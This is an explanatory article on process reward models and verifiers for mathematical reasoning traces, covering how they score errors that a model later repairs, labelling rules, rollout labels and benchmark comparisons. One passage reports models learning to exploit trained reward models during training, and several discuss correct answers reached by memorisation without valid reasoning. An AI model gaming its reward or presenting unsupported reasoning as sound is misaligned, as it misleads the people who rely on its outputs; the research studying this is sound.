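# Verifiers and rewards that score whether reasoning errors are caught and repaired

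## What does it mean to score a reasoning trace by whether its errors are repaired?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long stretch of working, called a thinking trace, before it gives its final answer. The trace contains the argument that leads to the answer, along with detours, mistakes and corrections. A verifier is any program or model that scores a trace or an answer. Wu (2025) points out in *Sailing by the Stars*, a survey of how language models learn from rewards, that "reward model", "verifier" and "evaluator" can all refer to the same thing. Developers use verifiers to choose among several answers and to decide which behaviour training should reinforce.

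Older verifiers mostly check only the final answer or look for the first wrong step. Some newer ones give credit when a model finds and corrects a mistake in its own trace. Researchers have tested these newer verifiers mainly on mathematics, with open models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, which are small compared with the leading commercial systems.

Reasoning traces that include self-correction became common only recently. In September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of its model o1. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that, through reinforcement learning, o1 "learns to recognize and correct its mistakes". On the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt each, compared with 12% for the company's earlier GPT-4o. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek described its training method in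 *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025). It rewarded a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero only for correct final answers and for placing its working between two markers. The model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and its traces grew longer. At one point the word "wait" suddenly became frequent in passages of reflection, where a model re-examines its earlier reasoning, whether or not it changes anything. In one published sample the model squares both sides of an equation, works on for several lines, then breaks off and starts again from the original equation.

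### One trace, three verdicts

A short invented example shows why reasoning traces are awkward to score. The question is how many integers from 1 to 60 are divisible by neither 4 nor 6.

1. There are 15 multiples of 4.
2. There are 10 multiples of 6.
3. So 25 integers are divisible by 4 or 6.
4. That leaves 60 − 25 = 35.
5. Wait, I counted the 5 multiples of 12 twice, so the total is 20.
6. 60 − 20 = 40.

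Step 3 is wrong because 12, 24, 36, 48 and 60 are multiples of both numbers. Step 4 subtracts correctly but uses the wrong total. Step 5 is a repair, meaning a later step that corrects an earlier mistake or replaces the reasoning that depended on it. The answer, 40, is correct.

A step here means a segment of a trace that a verifier scores as a unit. Real traces don't come divided into steps, so they are commonly split at blank lines. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) object that splitting long traces this way breaks up units of meaning and produces a great many steps to label. They fine-tuned a model on about 2,000 re-segmented traces to mark sensible boundaries as it wrote.

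Outcome-only checking scores a trace solely on whether its final answer is right. For a problem with a single numerical answer, a few lines of code can do this. The trace above has the right answer, so it gets full marks.

If every step must be valid, the example trace fails because of step 3. Most process reward models (PRMs), which are trained to score each step of a trace, use this standard. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) states it formally. It labels each prefix of a trace (the text up to and including step *t*) 1 if it contains a logical error and 0 if it does not. Once a prefix contains an error, every longer prefix does too, so the label can go from 0 to 1 but never back. The example gets 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1. Jia and colleagues train their model only on whether the final answer is correct, and they treat a correct answer as a sign that no prefix contains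 an error. That assumption fails on the example, which has a correct answer even though four of its six prefixes contain an error. Jia and colleagues recognize that the formula does not fit self-correction. Their main text covers only reasoning without it, and an appendix adapts the method to reflection and backtracking.

An unresolved error is a mistake on which the current line of reasoning still depends. The term comes from *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (Gan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which gives each prefix one of two states. G (good) means that the reasoning the model currently maintains is valid, and B (bad) means that it contains an unresolved error. The example runs G, G, B, B, G, G, because the error is unresolved after steps 3 and 4 and resolved after step 5. Step 3 is still false, but no later line relies on the 25 any more.

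### Why the every-step standard came first

Human labelling of steps began with models that rarely went back over their work. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) asked annotators to find the first major mistake in solutions to grade-school word problems. A mistake was major if the step was incorrect or if the solver could no longer reach the right answer "without undoing that step". Every step from the first major mistake onward counted as incorrect, even if a later step undid it. In the example, this would mark steps 3 to 6 as incorrect, including the correct answer. The training set had only 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

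Six months later, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) released PRM800K, an influential dataset of 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions to competition-style problems. Annotators marked each step positive, negative or neutral, and the researchers chose to supervise only up to the first incorrect step. This made the comparison with outcome-based training fairer, because both methods then provide the same information about a correct solution and differ only in whether they locate the mistake in a wrong one. It also kept labelling costs down. Both reasons are sound when one mistake spoils the rest of a solution, but neither accounts for a later step that repairs the mistake, such as step 5. Yang and colleagues found that PRMs from this tradition do worse on solutions that correct themselves than on solutions with no errors.

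### Clean, repaired and lucky traces

Suppose another model writes the same steps 1 to 4 as above, arrives at 35, and then states that the answer is 40 without mentioning the multiples of 12. Perhaps it has seen the problem before. The answer is right but the reasoning does not support it, so the trace is lucky. A clean trace would allow for the multiples of 12 from the start, and a failed one would stop at 35.

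| Trace | Final answer right? | Every step valid? | Unresolved error at the end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Yes | Yes | No |
| Repaired | Yes | No | No |
| Lucky | Yes | No | Yes |
| Failed | No | No | Yes |

Final-answer checking and the every-step standard each give the same verdict on the repaired trace as on the lucky one, so a verifier that applies both still can't distinguish them. The two traces differ only in the last column. A single check for unresolved errors at the end gives the same result for the repaired trace and the clean one, but checking after every step distinguishes them, because the clean trace stays in state G while the repaired one moves to B and then returns to G.

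Some published definitions do not separate repaired errors from unrepaired ones. *FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines a "flawed positive" as a trace that reaches the correct final answer but contains at least one logically invalid step. The definition is aimed at traces that guess the answer or jump to it, but the formula, taken literally, also covers traces that repair their errors. FAPO's training method deducts a penalty from the reward of any flawed positive. By default, a sound solution earns 1, a flawed positive earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −1. If a verifier applied the formula as written, a model would therefore lose reward for a mistake it went on to fix.

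Lucky traces are common enough to matter, though estimates vary widely. Ding and colleagues used a 32-billion-parameter model as judge and put flawed positives at 20–40% of the correct answers from three open models. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) reports 26.28% for a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, with Anthropic's Claude as judge. Uesato and colleagues used human annotators and easier problems, and found errors in 3.4% to 19.8% of correct solutions, depending on how they had trained the model. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), however, describes mismatches between answer and process as extremely rare on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and attributes this to the many possible answers, which make it hard to reach the right one by bad reasoning. Differences in judging probably explain part of the disagreement. Ding and colleagues noticed that many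 candidate judge models flagged trivia such as an unsimplified fraction. A count of correct answers with at least one invalid step is also a poor measure of luck, because it includes traces whose errors were repaired.

For *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), four annotators studied correct answers from a 4-billion-parameter model and sorted the unsound reasoning behind them into six patterns. The most frequent was applying an algebraic operation without checking that it was allowed. The "miracle step" of the title is a correct result that appears with no valid derivation, like the jump from 35 to 40 above. When the researchers made the model answer without working, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely candidates for 83% of the miracle-step problems, compared with 63% for the other patterns, which suggests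 that the model had memorised the answers. Larger models also produced false positives. On 32 problems chosen because the small model had only ever solved them by unsound reasoning, the false-positive rate was 4 in 29 for GPT-5-thinking and 12 in 25 for o4-mini, two leading models of 2025.

One of the six patterns in the table is an awkward fit. A model computes *x* = −5 where the true value is 5, but the problem asks for the absolute value of *x*, so the final answer is correct. The reasoning still depends on a false statement, so the error is unresolved even though it does no harm. To track unresolved errors, a verifier has to determine what each line depends on. Outcome-only checking just compares the final number with an answer key, and that simplicity is a large part of its appeal.

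### What people do with the scores

*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) distinguishes using PRMs while a model answers a question from using them to train it with reinforcement learning. The first use includes choosing among finished answers and steering an answer as the model writes it.

Best-of-N means sampling N answers to a question and keeping the one that the verifier scores highest. Lightman and colleagues tested their PRM this way. It picked a correct solution for 78.2% of a held-out set of competition problems, beating both a reward model trained only on outcomes and a majority vote, and its lead grew with N. They scored each solution by multiplying its step scores, which gives the estimated probability that every step is correct. This gives repaired traces low scores. If a PRM gives 0.95 to every sound step and 0.05 to step 3, the example scores at most 0.04, while a six-step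 trace with no visible flaw scores about 0.74, even if its answer is wrong because of an error the PRM missed. Yang and colleagues, and Gan and colleagues, use the last step's score instead, so a repaired trace can rank with a clean one if the verifier's scores can rise again after a mistake.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains that in step-level search the PRM scores candidates during generation, whereas in Best-of-N it scores complete answers. In the simplest version, the model proposes several next steps, the verifier keeps the best, and the model continues from there. Beam search keeps several partial traces at once. Gan and colleagues retain four, extend each in 4, 8 or 12 ways, and keep the best four of the results. How the verifier scores repairs therefore affects what the model writes next. If all the surviving partial traces already contain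 the wrong 25, a verifier that marks every step after a first error as wrong has no basis for scoring "I counted the multiples of 12 twice" above a line that carries on from 35, and the search may well discard the repair. Step-level selection also has a mixed record. In early experiments, Uesato and colleagues found that it raised final-answer error by 1–2% compared with ranking full solutions.

The remaining use is as a reward in reinforcement learning, where a model produces answers, receives scores for them and shifts towards whatever scored well. Many of the experiments use GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a method introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question the model writes a group of G answers, which receive rewards r₁ to r_G. The advantage of answer *i*, the quantity that decides how strongly training encourages or discourages it, is

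$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

The method makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely, and it limits how far any single update can move the model. If the clean, repaired, lucky and failed traces form a group of four and only the final answer is rewarded, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0. Each correct trace then has an advantage of about 0.58, and the failed one has about −1.73, so training encourages the lucky trace as much as the clean one. Training also applies the same advantage to every token (a word or piece of a word) in a trace, so it reinforces the mistaken sum in step 3 of the repaired trace as strongly as the correction in step 5.

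*DeepSeekMath* also describes a version with process rewards. A PRM scores each step, the method normalises those scores across the group, and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later ones. This version did better than the outcome-only one in a test on a 1.3-billion-parameter model. But the reward for a repair is also credited to the tokens before it, including the mistake. DeepSeek's researchers left trained reward models out of the reasoning part of *DeepSeek-R1* because they had seen models learn to exploit them during large-scale training. Gan and colleagues use process scores only for groups in which every answer is wrong. With final-answer rewards alone, the rewards in such a group are identical, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the question under GRPO. The other groups still use the final-answer reward.

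## Why do standard process reward models misjudge traces that correct themselves?

Yang and colleagues measured the problem with two sets of mathematics solutions that all reached the right answer. Solutions in one set had no wrong steps, while those in the other had wrong steps that the model later corrected. Three open PRMs, each with 7 billion parameters, judged whether each solution was correct. Because every answer was right, a PRM's accuracy is the share of solutions it accepted.

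| PRM | Error-free solutions | Repaired solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Math-Shepherd | 0.79 | 0.27 |
| Skywork | 0.93 | 0.59 |

All three did worse on the repaired solutions, and Math-Shepherd rejected almost three-quarters of them. It is less clear how much of the gap comes from the repairs. The paper's main text omits the number of solutions in each set, the rule that turned step scores into a verdict, and whether the two sets were equally difficult. Models reflect more on hard problems. Traces from the researchers' own model averaged 2.5 reflection words, such as "reconsider", on grade-school problems and 12 on AIME problems. Some of the gap may therefore come from harder problems and longer traces.

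Standard PRMs tend to underrate repaired traces for three reasons. Their training data contain few repairs, the theory behind their labels treats an error as permanent, and the usual ways of combining step scores let one low score decide the result.

### Labels that stop at the first error

First-error labelling marks steps as correct up to the first mistake, then either marks all later steps as wrong or leaves them unlabelled. Lightman and colleagues collected about 95% of PRM800K's labels by giving annotators a complete solution and ending the task at the first step they marked negative. For the rest, annotators judged several candidates for each next step, and the solution continued from one they had approved. Neither procedure produced labels for what follows a mistake. The divisibility example would be labelled positive, positive, negative, and the correction in step 5 would never enter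 the training set. Only 14.2% of the solutions end in a correct answer, because the researchers deliberately picked convincing wrong ones, so few could have contained a successful repair anyway.

Math-Shepherd's training data use rollout labels, which can be given to every step, including those after a mistake. A model continues from a given step several times, and the label depends on how often it reaches the correct answer. But the solutions are short, and models that write short solutions rarely correct themselves. To examine what happens after an error, Gan and colleagues had a 32-billion-parameter model label about 10,000 pairs of steps, because they found so few examples in public data.

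They also tested how well a PRM trained on part of PRM800K could choose among 8 to 128 answers to MATH-500 problems. For five of the six models that wrote the answers, the PRM's choices were correct more often than a single random answer. For the sixth, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's long traces, the PRM chose a correct answer 46.0% of the time, compared with 51.6% for a single random answer and 62.4% for a reward model trained only on final-answer correctness. Long traces differ from PRM800K's solutions in more ways than their repairs, so the repairs may not fully explain this result.

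An experiment by Yang and colleagues suggests that those other differences matter a good deal. They labelled long, self-correcting traces in full, then trained one PRM on all the labels and another on the same traces cut at the first error. Choosing among 64 answers, the fully trained PRM scored 79.2% on MATH-500, about one point above the other's 78.0%. On AIME 2024 the scores were 23.3% and 20.0%, a difference of one problem in thirty. A third PRM, trained on the older, shorter solutions in PRM800K, scored 71.2% on MATH-500, eight points below the fully trained PRM. The two datasets also differ in who labelled them, so trace length alone can't explain that gap.

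A more basic problem is that traces can also be too long for the PRM. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) points out that most open PRMs accept only short inputs, for example 4,000 tokens, while reasoning models can write 32,000. The AIME traces in Yang and colleagues' data averaged almost 13,000 tokens.

### The assumption that an error is permanent

Stopping at the first error makes sense if no later step can be right. Jia and colleagues justify their version of the rule by arguing that later steps inherit the error, so it is unclear what it would mean for one of them to be correct on its own. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, say the literature commonly assumes a similar rule, under which every step after a wrong one also counts as wrong. Under this rule, steps 5 and 6 of the example are wrong even though what they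 state is true.

Lee and colleagues trained PRMs on this assumption and compared them with outcome models on questions from 14 fields, including law and medicine. One PRM was generative: it wrote out a check of each step before giving a verdict. The checks in its training data ended at the first mistake, so none covered a correction. This PRM did worse than a generative model that judged each solution as a whole. The researchers attribute this to noisy step labels and the difficulty of scoring long traces, including those that recover from an error.

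When the verdict on a solution depends on every step, the risk of misjudging it grows with its length. If a process reward model (PRM) wrongly flags 2% of sound steps, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag at least one step in 26% of flawless 15-step solutions and 87% of flawless 100-step solutions.

The assumption does hold when nothing is ever withdrawn from a derivation. In their appendix on backtracking, Jia and colleagues represent reasoning as a graph whose nodes are statements and whose arrows run from premises to conclusions. If the graph contains an error, adding statements can't make it sound, but deleting statements can. They propose rebuilding the derivation after each step from the statements still in force, then scoring that derivation. In the example, step 5 would replace the totals 25 and 35 with 20. The proposal is conceptual and they report no experiments on it.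 It also requires a way to determine exactly what a "wait" withdraws.

ProcessBench, the main benchmark for PRMs, does little to expose the problem. It scores PRMs on locating the first wrong step, so a PRM can do well without recognising a single repair. The benchmark's solutions also come from models that don't write thinking traces, as *OPV* (Wu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) points out.

### Turning step scores into one score

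Suppose a PRM gives the six steps of the example scores of 0.95, 0.93, 0.20, 0.15, 0.40 and 0.45. Steps 3 and 4 deserve their low scores, but the scores recover only partly after the correction. To rank the trace against others, a developer has to reduce these six numbers to one. The right-hand column below shows what would happen if the PRM credited the repair by scoring steps 5 and 6 at 0.95 each.

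| Rule | Scores as given | Repair recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Product | 0.005 | 0.024 |
| Mean | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| Last step | 0.45 | 0.95 |

If a trace's score is the minimum of its step scores, no later step can raise it, even one that repairs the error. Multiplying the step scores has the same problem, because each score is at most 1 and an extra step never increases the product. Under both rules, the trace ranks low even if the PRM correctly identifies the error and its repair.

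Taking the mean of the step scores limits the penalty for a repaired error, but it limits the penalty for an unrepaired one just as much. In a 30-step trace with 29 scores of 0.95 and one of 0.05, the mean is 0.92 whether the bad step was a harmless slip or the one on which the answer depends. Only the last-step rule, which uses the final step's score alone, can remove the penalty completely. It requires the PRM's final score to reflect whether the error still matters, and if that score is wrong, no other score can compensate.

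The right way to combine step scores also depends on what each score means. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) explains that multiplying the scores or taking the minimum is reasonable when each score is the probability that one step is correct. A PRM trained on rollout labels instead estimates the chance of reaching the right answer from the current point. Its last score already takes the whole solution into account, and in the paper's tests of such PRMs, using only the last score clearly beat using the minimum or the product. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) reports the same result and observes that using only the last score amounts to using the PRM as an outcome model. The PRM still beat a model trained on outcomes alone, which suggests that learning from step labels helps even when the earlier step scores go unused.

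In other studies, the choice of rule has made little difference. Lightman and colleagues scored only 0.6 percentage points lower with the minimum than with the product, and they noted that the product slightly penalises longer solutions. In *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025), the mean did slightly better, but the researchers kept the minimum, arguing that a single error invalidates a proof. Lee and colleagues found only marginal differences among all four rules in the table.

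These results don't rule out the minimum and product rules as causes of the misjudgment. Lightman and colleagues' solutions contained few repairs, so there were few cases where the rules could give different results. A PRM that has learned to treat everything after an error as wrong will probably give the last step a low score too, in which case switching to the last-step rule doesn't help. The PRM that did worse than a random choice in Gan and colleagues' test was already using that rule.

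### Too lenient or too harsh

A PRM can fail on self-correcting traces by rejecting correct steps or by accepting wrong ones. Yang and colleagues tested for both errors on the individual steps of 800 solutions to MATH-500 and AIME problems. OpenAI's o1 and human annotators supplied the reference labels, which count a successful repair as correct. In the table, precision is the share of accepted steps that were correct, and recall is the share of correct steps that the PRM accepted.

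| PRM | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.634 | 0.972 |
| Trained on PRM800K | 0.640 | 0.963 |
| Trained on Math-Shepherd data | 0.613 | 0.994 |
| Math-Shepherd (released model) | 0.863 | 0.376 |
| Skywork | 0.936 | 0.351 |

The first three are too lenient. They accept nearly every correct step, but more than a third of what they accept is wrong. The Qwen model scored 0.88 on repaired solutions, but it may have accepted many of them because it missed the errors, not because it recognised the repairs. The released Math-Shepherd model and Skywork are too harsh and reject over 60% of correct steps. The two PRMs trained on Math-Shepherd data err in opposite directions, so the data alone can't determine whether a PRM is lenient or harsh.

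Most tests on other long traces find PRMs lenient. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeltaBench, a set of 1,236 traces from reasoning models in mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-4 divided each trace into sections, and human annotators marked every section that contained an error. The best PRM, again the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, achieved an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 29.2 out of 100. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 26.4 and Skywork scored 2.2. GPT-4-turbo, a general-purpose model prompted to look for errors, scored highest at 40.8.

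The PRMs' results on DeltaBench depend partly on an arbitrary cut-off, since the researchers counted a section as flagged if its score fell more than one standard deviation below the average. On a measure that needs no cut-off, the section that the Qwen model scored lowest contained an error in about half the traces. DeltaBench tests only whether a PRM finds errors, so it can't show whether a PRM would wrongly penalise a repaired trace.

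The PRMs' performance on DeltaBench held fairly steady as traces got longer, which seems to contradict Lee and colleagues. But DeltaBench scores each section separately, whereas Lee and colleagues scored whole solutions, and a constant error rate per section still produces more misjudged solutions as the number of sections grows.

Outside mathematics, *LSR-Ben* (2026) finds that PRMs tend to overlook errors in logical and scientific reasoning, while general-purpose models used as judges tend to report too many. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) reports a similar weakness on solutions with deliberately inserted flaws. When the flawed reasoning still reached the right answer, a PRM's accuracy fell to 67.8%. It caught 91% of circular arguments but only 49% of missing steps, the kind of gap that lets a trace reach the right answer by luck. Simply making PRMs more lenient would make them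 miss more of these flaws.

### Where strictness is right

Requiring every step to be correct is the right standard for a finished proof. A reader who relies on the proof needs each line to follow from those before it, so a false line is a defect even if the conclusion is true. A thinking trace is closer to a mathematician's scratch paper, where an abandoned attempt does no harm.

Wu and colleagues apply the strict standard to a condensed solution instead of the full trace. A language model first shortens the trace, leaving out failed attempts, recalculations and assumptions that were later overturned. A 32-billion-parameter verifier then looks for the first error in what remains. The repaired example would shrink to 15 multiples of 4, 10 multiples of 6, 5 counted twice, 20 in total and 40 left over, and it would pass. The lucky trace would still jump from 35 to 40 and fail. In a public dataset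 of reasoning traces whose makers had checked only the final answers, the verifier estimated that 7.0% of the solutions were unsound.

Standard PRMs struggle with reasoning models' solutions even after the detours and repairs are removed. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen PRM had an F1 score of 87.8 for detecting whether a ProcessBench solution contained an error, but only 70.4 on Wu and colleagues' condensed solutions from stronger models. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to subtler mistakes and harder kinds of problem.

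The approach also depends on the summary being faithful to the trace. If the summarising model adds a justification that the trace lacked, a trace that reached the right answer by luck will look soundly reasoned. And because the summary can only be written once the trace is complete, this kind of verifier can't guide a model while it is still writing.

Condensing a trace also discards evidence about how the reasoning went. In *The Shape of Overthinking*, Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026) studied 6,000 traces that an 8-billion-parameter model wrote for AIME problems. Traces with an early, isolated repair often ended in a correct answer, while incorrect traces more often contained substantial, persistent backtracking that clustered late.

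## How should steps be labelled when an earlier mistake may be repaired?

Labelling the steps after a mistake requires a rule for telling a repair from a continuation of the mistake, and Yang and colleagues use two. Under error propagation, a step is wrong if it builds on an earlier error without correcting it or starting a new approach. Under error cessation, a step that follows an error is right if it corrects the error or starts a sound new approach.

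In the divisibility example, with 1 for a correct step and 0 for a wrong one, first-error labelling gives 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 if it counts later steps as wrong. The new rules give 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, because step 4 counts as error propagation, step 5 counts as error cessation, and step 6 follows from the corrected total.

Yang and colleagues give a longer example with 11 steps. The problem lists distances and times for five runners and asks who had the second-highest average speed. In step 5, the model divides 4 by 2.5 to find Briana's speed and gets 0.625 instead of 1.6. Steps 6 and 7 rank the runners using that figure. Step 8 begins with "Wait, let's recheck", but inverts the same division and confirms the wrong ranking. Step 9 identifies the mistake and puts Briana second. The labels are 1 for steps 1 to 4, 0 for steps 5 to 8, and 1 for steps 9 to 11. Step 8 gets a 0 because it re-examines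 the error without fixing it, so the rules don't reward a step merely for sounding reflective.

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) still uses first-error labels, on the grounds that the correctness of later steps may be ambiguous. The two rules remove much but not all of the ambiguity. Suppose the divisibility example had an extra line after step 4: "There are 5 multiples of 12." The line is true and doesn't use the 25, but it doesn't yet correct anything. It is not error propagation as Yang and colleagues define it in their main text. The prompt they gave their labelling model is stricter, telling it to score any step after an error 0 unless the step makes a correction or introduces a new idea.

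*AudioProcessBench* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) labels 3,872 traces that answer questions about sound recordings, using a different rule. It marks a later step wrong if the step uses an earlier error to advance the argument, so the extra line would count as correct. It also excuses a false claim if no step on the way to the final answer relies on it. Read literally, that could excuse even step 3 of the example, since the answer 40 doesn't depend on the 25. Such labels also depend on which claims the model later abandons, which a verifier can't determine from an unfinished trace.

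### Rollout labels measure the chance of success

Paying people to apply such rules is expensive. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, introduced rollout labels as an automatic substitute. They define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. A model called the completer continues the solution from step *t* several times, eight in their experiments. If continuation *j* ends in answer *a*ⱼ and the correct answer is *a*\*, the step can receive either of two labels:

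$$y_t^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_j = a^* \text{ for at least one } j \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad y_t^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[a_j = a^*]$$

A step's hard label is 1 if any continuation from it succeeds, and its soft label is the share of continuations that succeed. Wang and colleagues trained their PRM on hard labels.

Neither formula measures whether the step is valid, which is a problem when the completer can correct its own mistakes. Suppose it continues from the false total in step 3, and each continuation has a 0.3 chance of correcting the double count and reaching 40. If the continuations are independent, the probability that at least one of eight succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 0.94, so the wrong step is almost always labelled "correct". With sixteen continuations, the probability rises above 0.99.

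The soft label for step 3 would average 0.3, but so would the label for a sound step in a hard problem if the completer had a 0.3 chance of success from there. A stricter threshold can't separate the two. If a step needed four successes out of eight to pass, each would pass only 19% of the time. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* reports that raising the threshold from one success in eight to seven made PRMs worse both at choosing answers and at finding errors.

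*Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) reports a seemingly opposite problem. Steps labelled correct on the basis of very few successful completions behave in training like wrong steps mislabelled as correct, partly because the completer corrects itself later. Both findings make sense if the steps with few successes include both repaired errors and sound steps in hard problems. Marking all of these steps wrong would then correct the labels on the errors but mislabel the sound steps.

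*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared rollout labels from four completers with human labels on ProcessBench. The rollouts placed the first error too early when a completer failed after a sound step, and too late when it repaired a mistake. On questions that the completers usually solved, late placement was more common than early placement. A stronger completer therefore reduces early placement but increases late placement.

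One remedy is to divide the completer's success rate after a step by its success rate when it starts the question from scratch. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) proposes this ratio as a measure of a step's contribution, and SCAN uses a version of it for steps close to the first apparent error. If the completer solves the divisibility problem 60% of the time from scratch and 30% of the time after step 3, the ratio is 0.5. This distinguishes a harmful step from a hard question, but it can't detect a mistake that the completer always repairs, because the ratio stays at 1. The chance of recovery is still worth measuring, but it doesn't show whether a step is correct.

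### A reasoning model as the judge

Yang and colleagues used a judge model instead of rollouts to label steps. Their fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model, which marks its own step boundaries, generated solutions to problems from the MATH training set and the 1983 to 2023 AIME papers. A reasoning model was then given each solution with the problem and reference answer, and it applied the propagation and cessation rules to label every step 0 or 1, with a short reason. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM on 1.7 million samples collected this way.

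On their step-level test set, the PRM reached an F1 score of 0.828, versus 0.768 for the best existing model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. Its precision was 0.850 and its recall 0.806, so it was neither as lenient nor as harsh as the PRMs in the previous section. However, the test somewhat favours this PRM because the reference labels follow the same rules as its training labels, while the other PRMs learned different definitions of a correct step.

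The PRM also chose among 64 answers to each MATH-500 problem and picked a correct one 81.6% of the time, compared with 77.8% for the next best, the released Math-Shepherd model. The two tied on AIME 2024 at 26.7%, or eight problems out of thirty. The PRM's lead over the average of the other PRMs grew from 0.4 percentage points on grade-school problems to 8.0 on AIME, where the traces are longest and contain the most reflection. One would expect this pattern if the labels help with repairs, although eight points on AIME is only two or three problems.

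These results are harder to interpret because, under the judge's prompt, the final step's label depends only on the answer. The label is 1 if the answer matches the reference answer and 0 if it doesn't. Yang and colleagues rank answers by the final step's score, so they pick the winner using a score trained on final-answer correctness. The lucky trace, which jumps from 35 to 40 without explanation, would get a 1 for its last step, just like the repaired trace. The baselines don't include an outcome-only model trained on the same solutions, so we can't tell how much the labels on earlier steps contributed to the 81.6%.

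Much of the benefit of full labelling seems to come from having more labels. In an extension of their comparison with first-error labelling, they gave the first-error PRM extra solutions until it had as many step labels as the PRM trained on full labels. Choosing among 64 answers, both then scored 79.2% on MATH-500. On AIME, the PRM with full labels still led by 23.3% to 16.7%, a difference of two problems. A label on a step after an error seems to be worth about as much as any other label, at least for choosing answers to problems of MATH-500 difficulty.

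### What rollouts cost, and how far they agree

To compare rollout labels with judge labels, Yang and colleagues made rollout labels for nearly a million steps, using eight continuations per step. This took about 23,040 hours on A100 chips, or roughly 83 seconds of chip time per step. They describe labelling with a judge as much faster but give no equivalent figure. On MATH-500, a PRM trained on the rollout labels picked a correct answer from 64 candidates 76.0% of the time, compared with 78.6% for a PRM trained on judge labels for the same solutions. The difference was larger when a fine-tuned Llama model wrote the candidates, with 43.6% for rollout labels and 51.8% for judge labels.

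Two completers, one based on Qwen and one on Llama, also labelled the steps of the same 1,000 solutions. They gave the same hard label to only 79% of the steps, and agreed less often on solutions with more steps. Whether a step is valid can't depend on which model continues from it, so one of the two labels must be wrong for the other 21% of steps. Both labels may also be wrong for some of the steps where they match.

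The Qwen researchers compared the same two labelling methods on 860,000 shorter solutions, with a 72-billion-parameter model as judge. They also trained a PRM on the human labels in PRM800K, which cover fewer and different solutions. The first results column gives the F1 score for finding the first error on ProcessBench, and the second gives average accuracy when choosing among eight answers.

| Source of labels | Finding the first error | Choosing among 8 answers |
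|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Judge model | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human annotators | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The order reverses between the columns, although the differences in the second column are small. Rollout labels record the chance of reaching the right answer, so it isn't surprising that they do relatively well at picking answers and badly at locating mistakes. A developer who tests a PRM only by the answers it chooses could easily miss this weakness.

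### Discarding successes that came from a repair

In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) keep the rollouts but change which successes count, a method they call reflection-aware label correction. When a continuation reaches the right answer, a judge model reads the problem, the earlier steps, the step in question and the continuation. If the continuation succeeded by revising that step, it counts as a failure for that step. The hard label then depends on the remaining successes.

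In the worked example, every success after step 3 comes from noticing the double count. A perfect judge would discard all of these successes, and step 3 would get a 0. If the judge misses even one repair, step 3 gets a 1. With a judge that catches 90% of repairs, each continuation has a 0.03 chance of being wrongly counted as a success, and step 3 gets the wrong label about 22% of the time, far less than the 94% without a judge.

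Xie and colleagues checked their labels against the human ones in PRM800K. With a general-purpose 7-billion-parameter model as completer and another as judge, the labels' F1 score rose from 0.521 to 0.685 and their accuracy from 61.0% to 68.2%, though nearly a third still disagreed with the human labels. Completers specialised in mathematics produced better labels to begin with and gained less, and a 14-billion-parameter judge was not consistently better than the smaller one.

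They then trained PRMs on about a million steps. The last row of the table includes a second technique, meant mainly to correct the labels of sound steps that the rollouts had marked wrong. The PRM rescores its own training data, and where its score differs from a label by more than a set amount, the score replaces the label for the next round of training.

| Training labels | ProcessBench F1 | Choosing among 8 answers |
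|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rollout labels | 30.4 | 71.5% |
| Repaired successes discarded | 44.3 | 74.7% |
| Labels also revised by the PRM | 57.4 | 75.9% |

Discarding the repaired successes accounts for about half of the total gain in finding errors and most of the gain in choosing answers. The answers came from a 14-billion-parameter model, which scored 72.7% with a single answer and 75.8% by majority vote. Selecting answers with a PRM trained on ordinary rollout labels was less accurate than taking a single answer, and the best PRM only matched majority vote.

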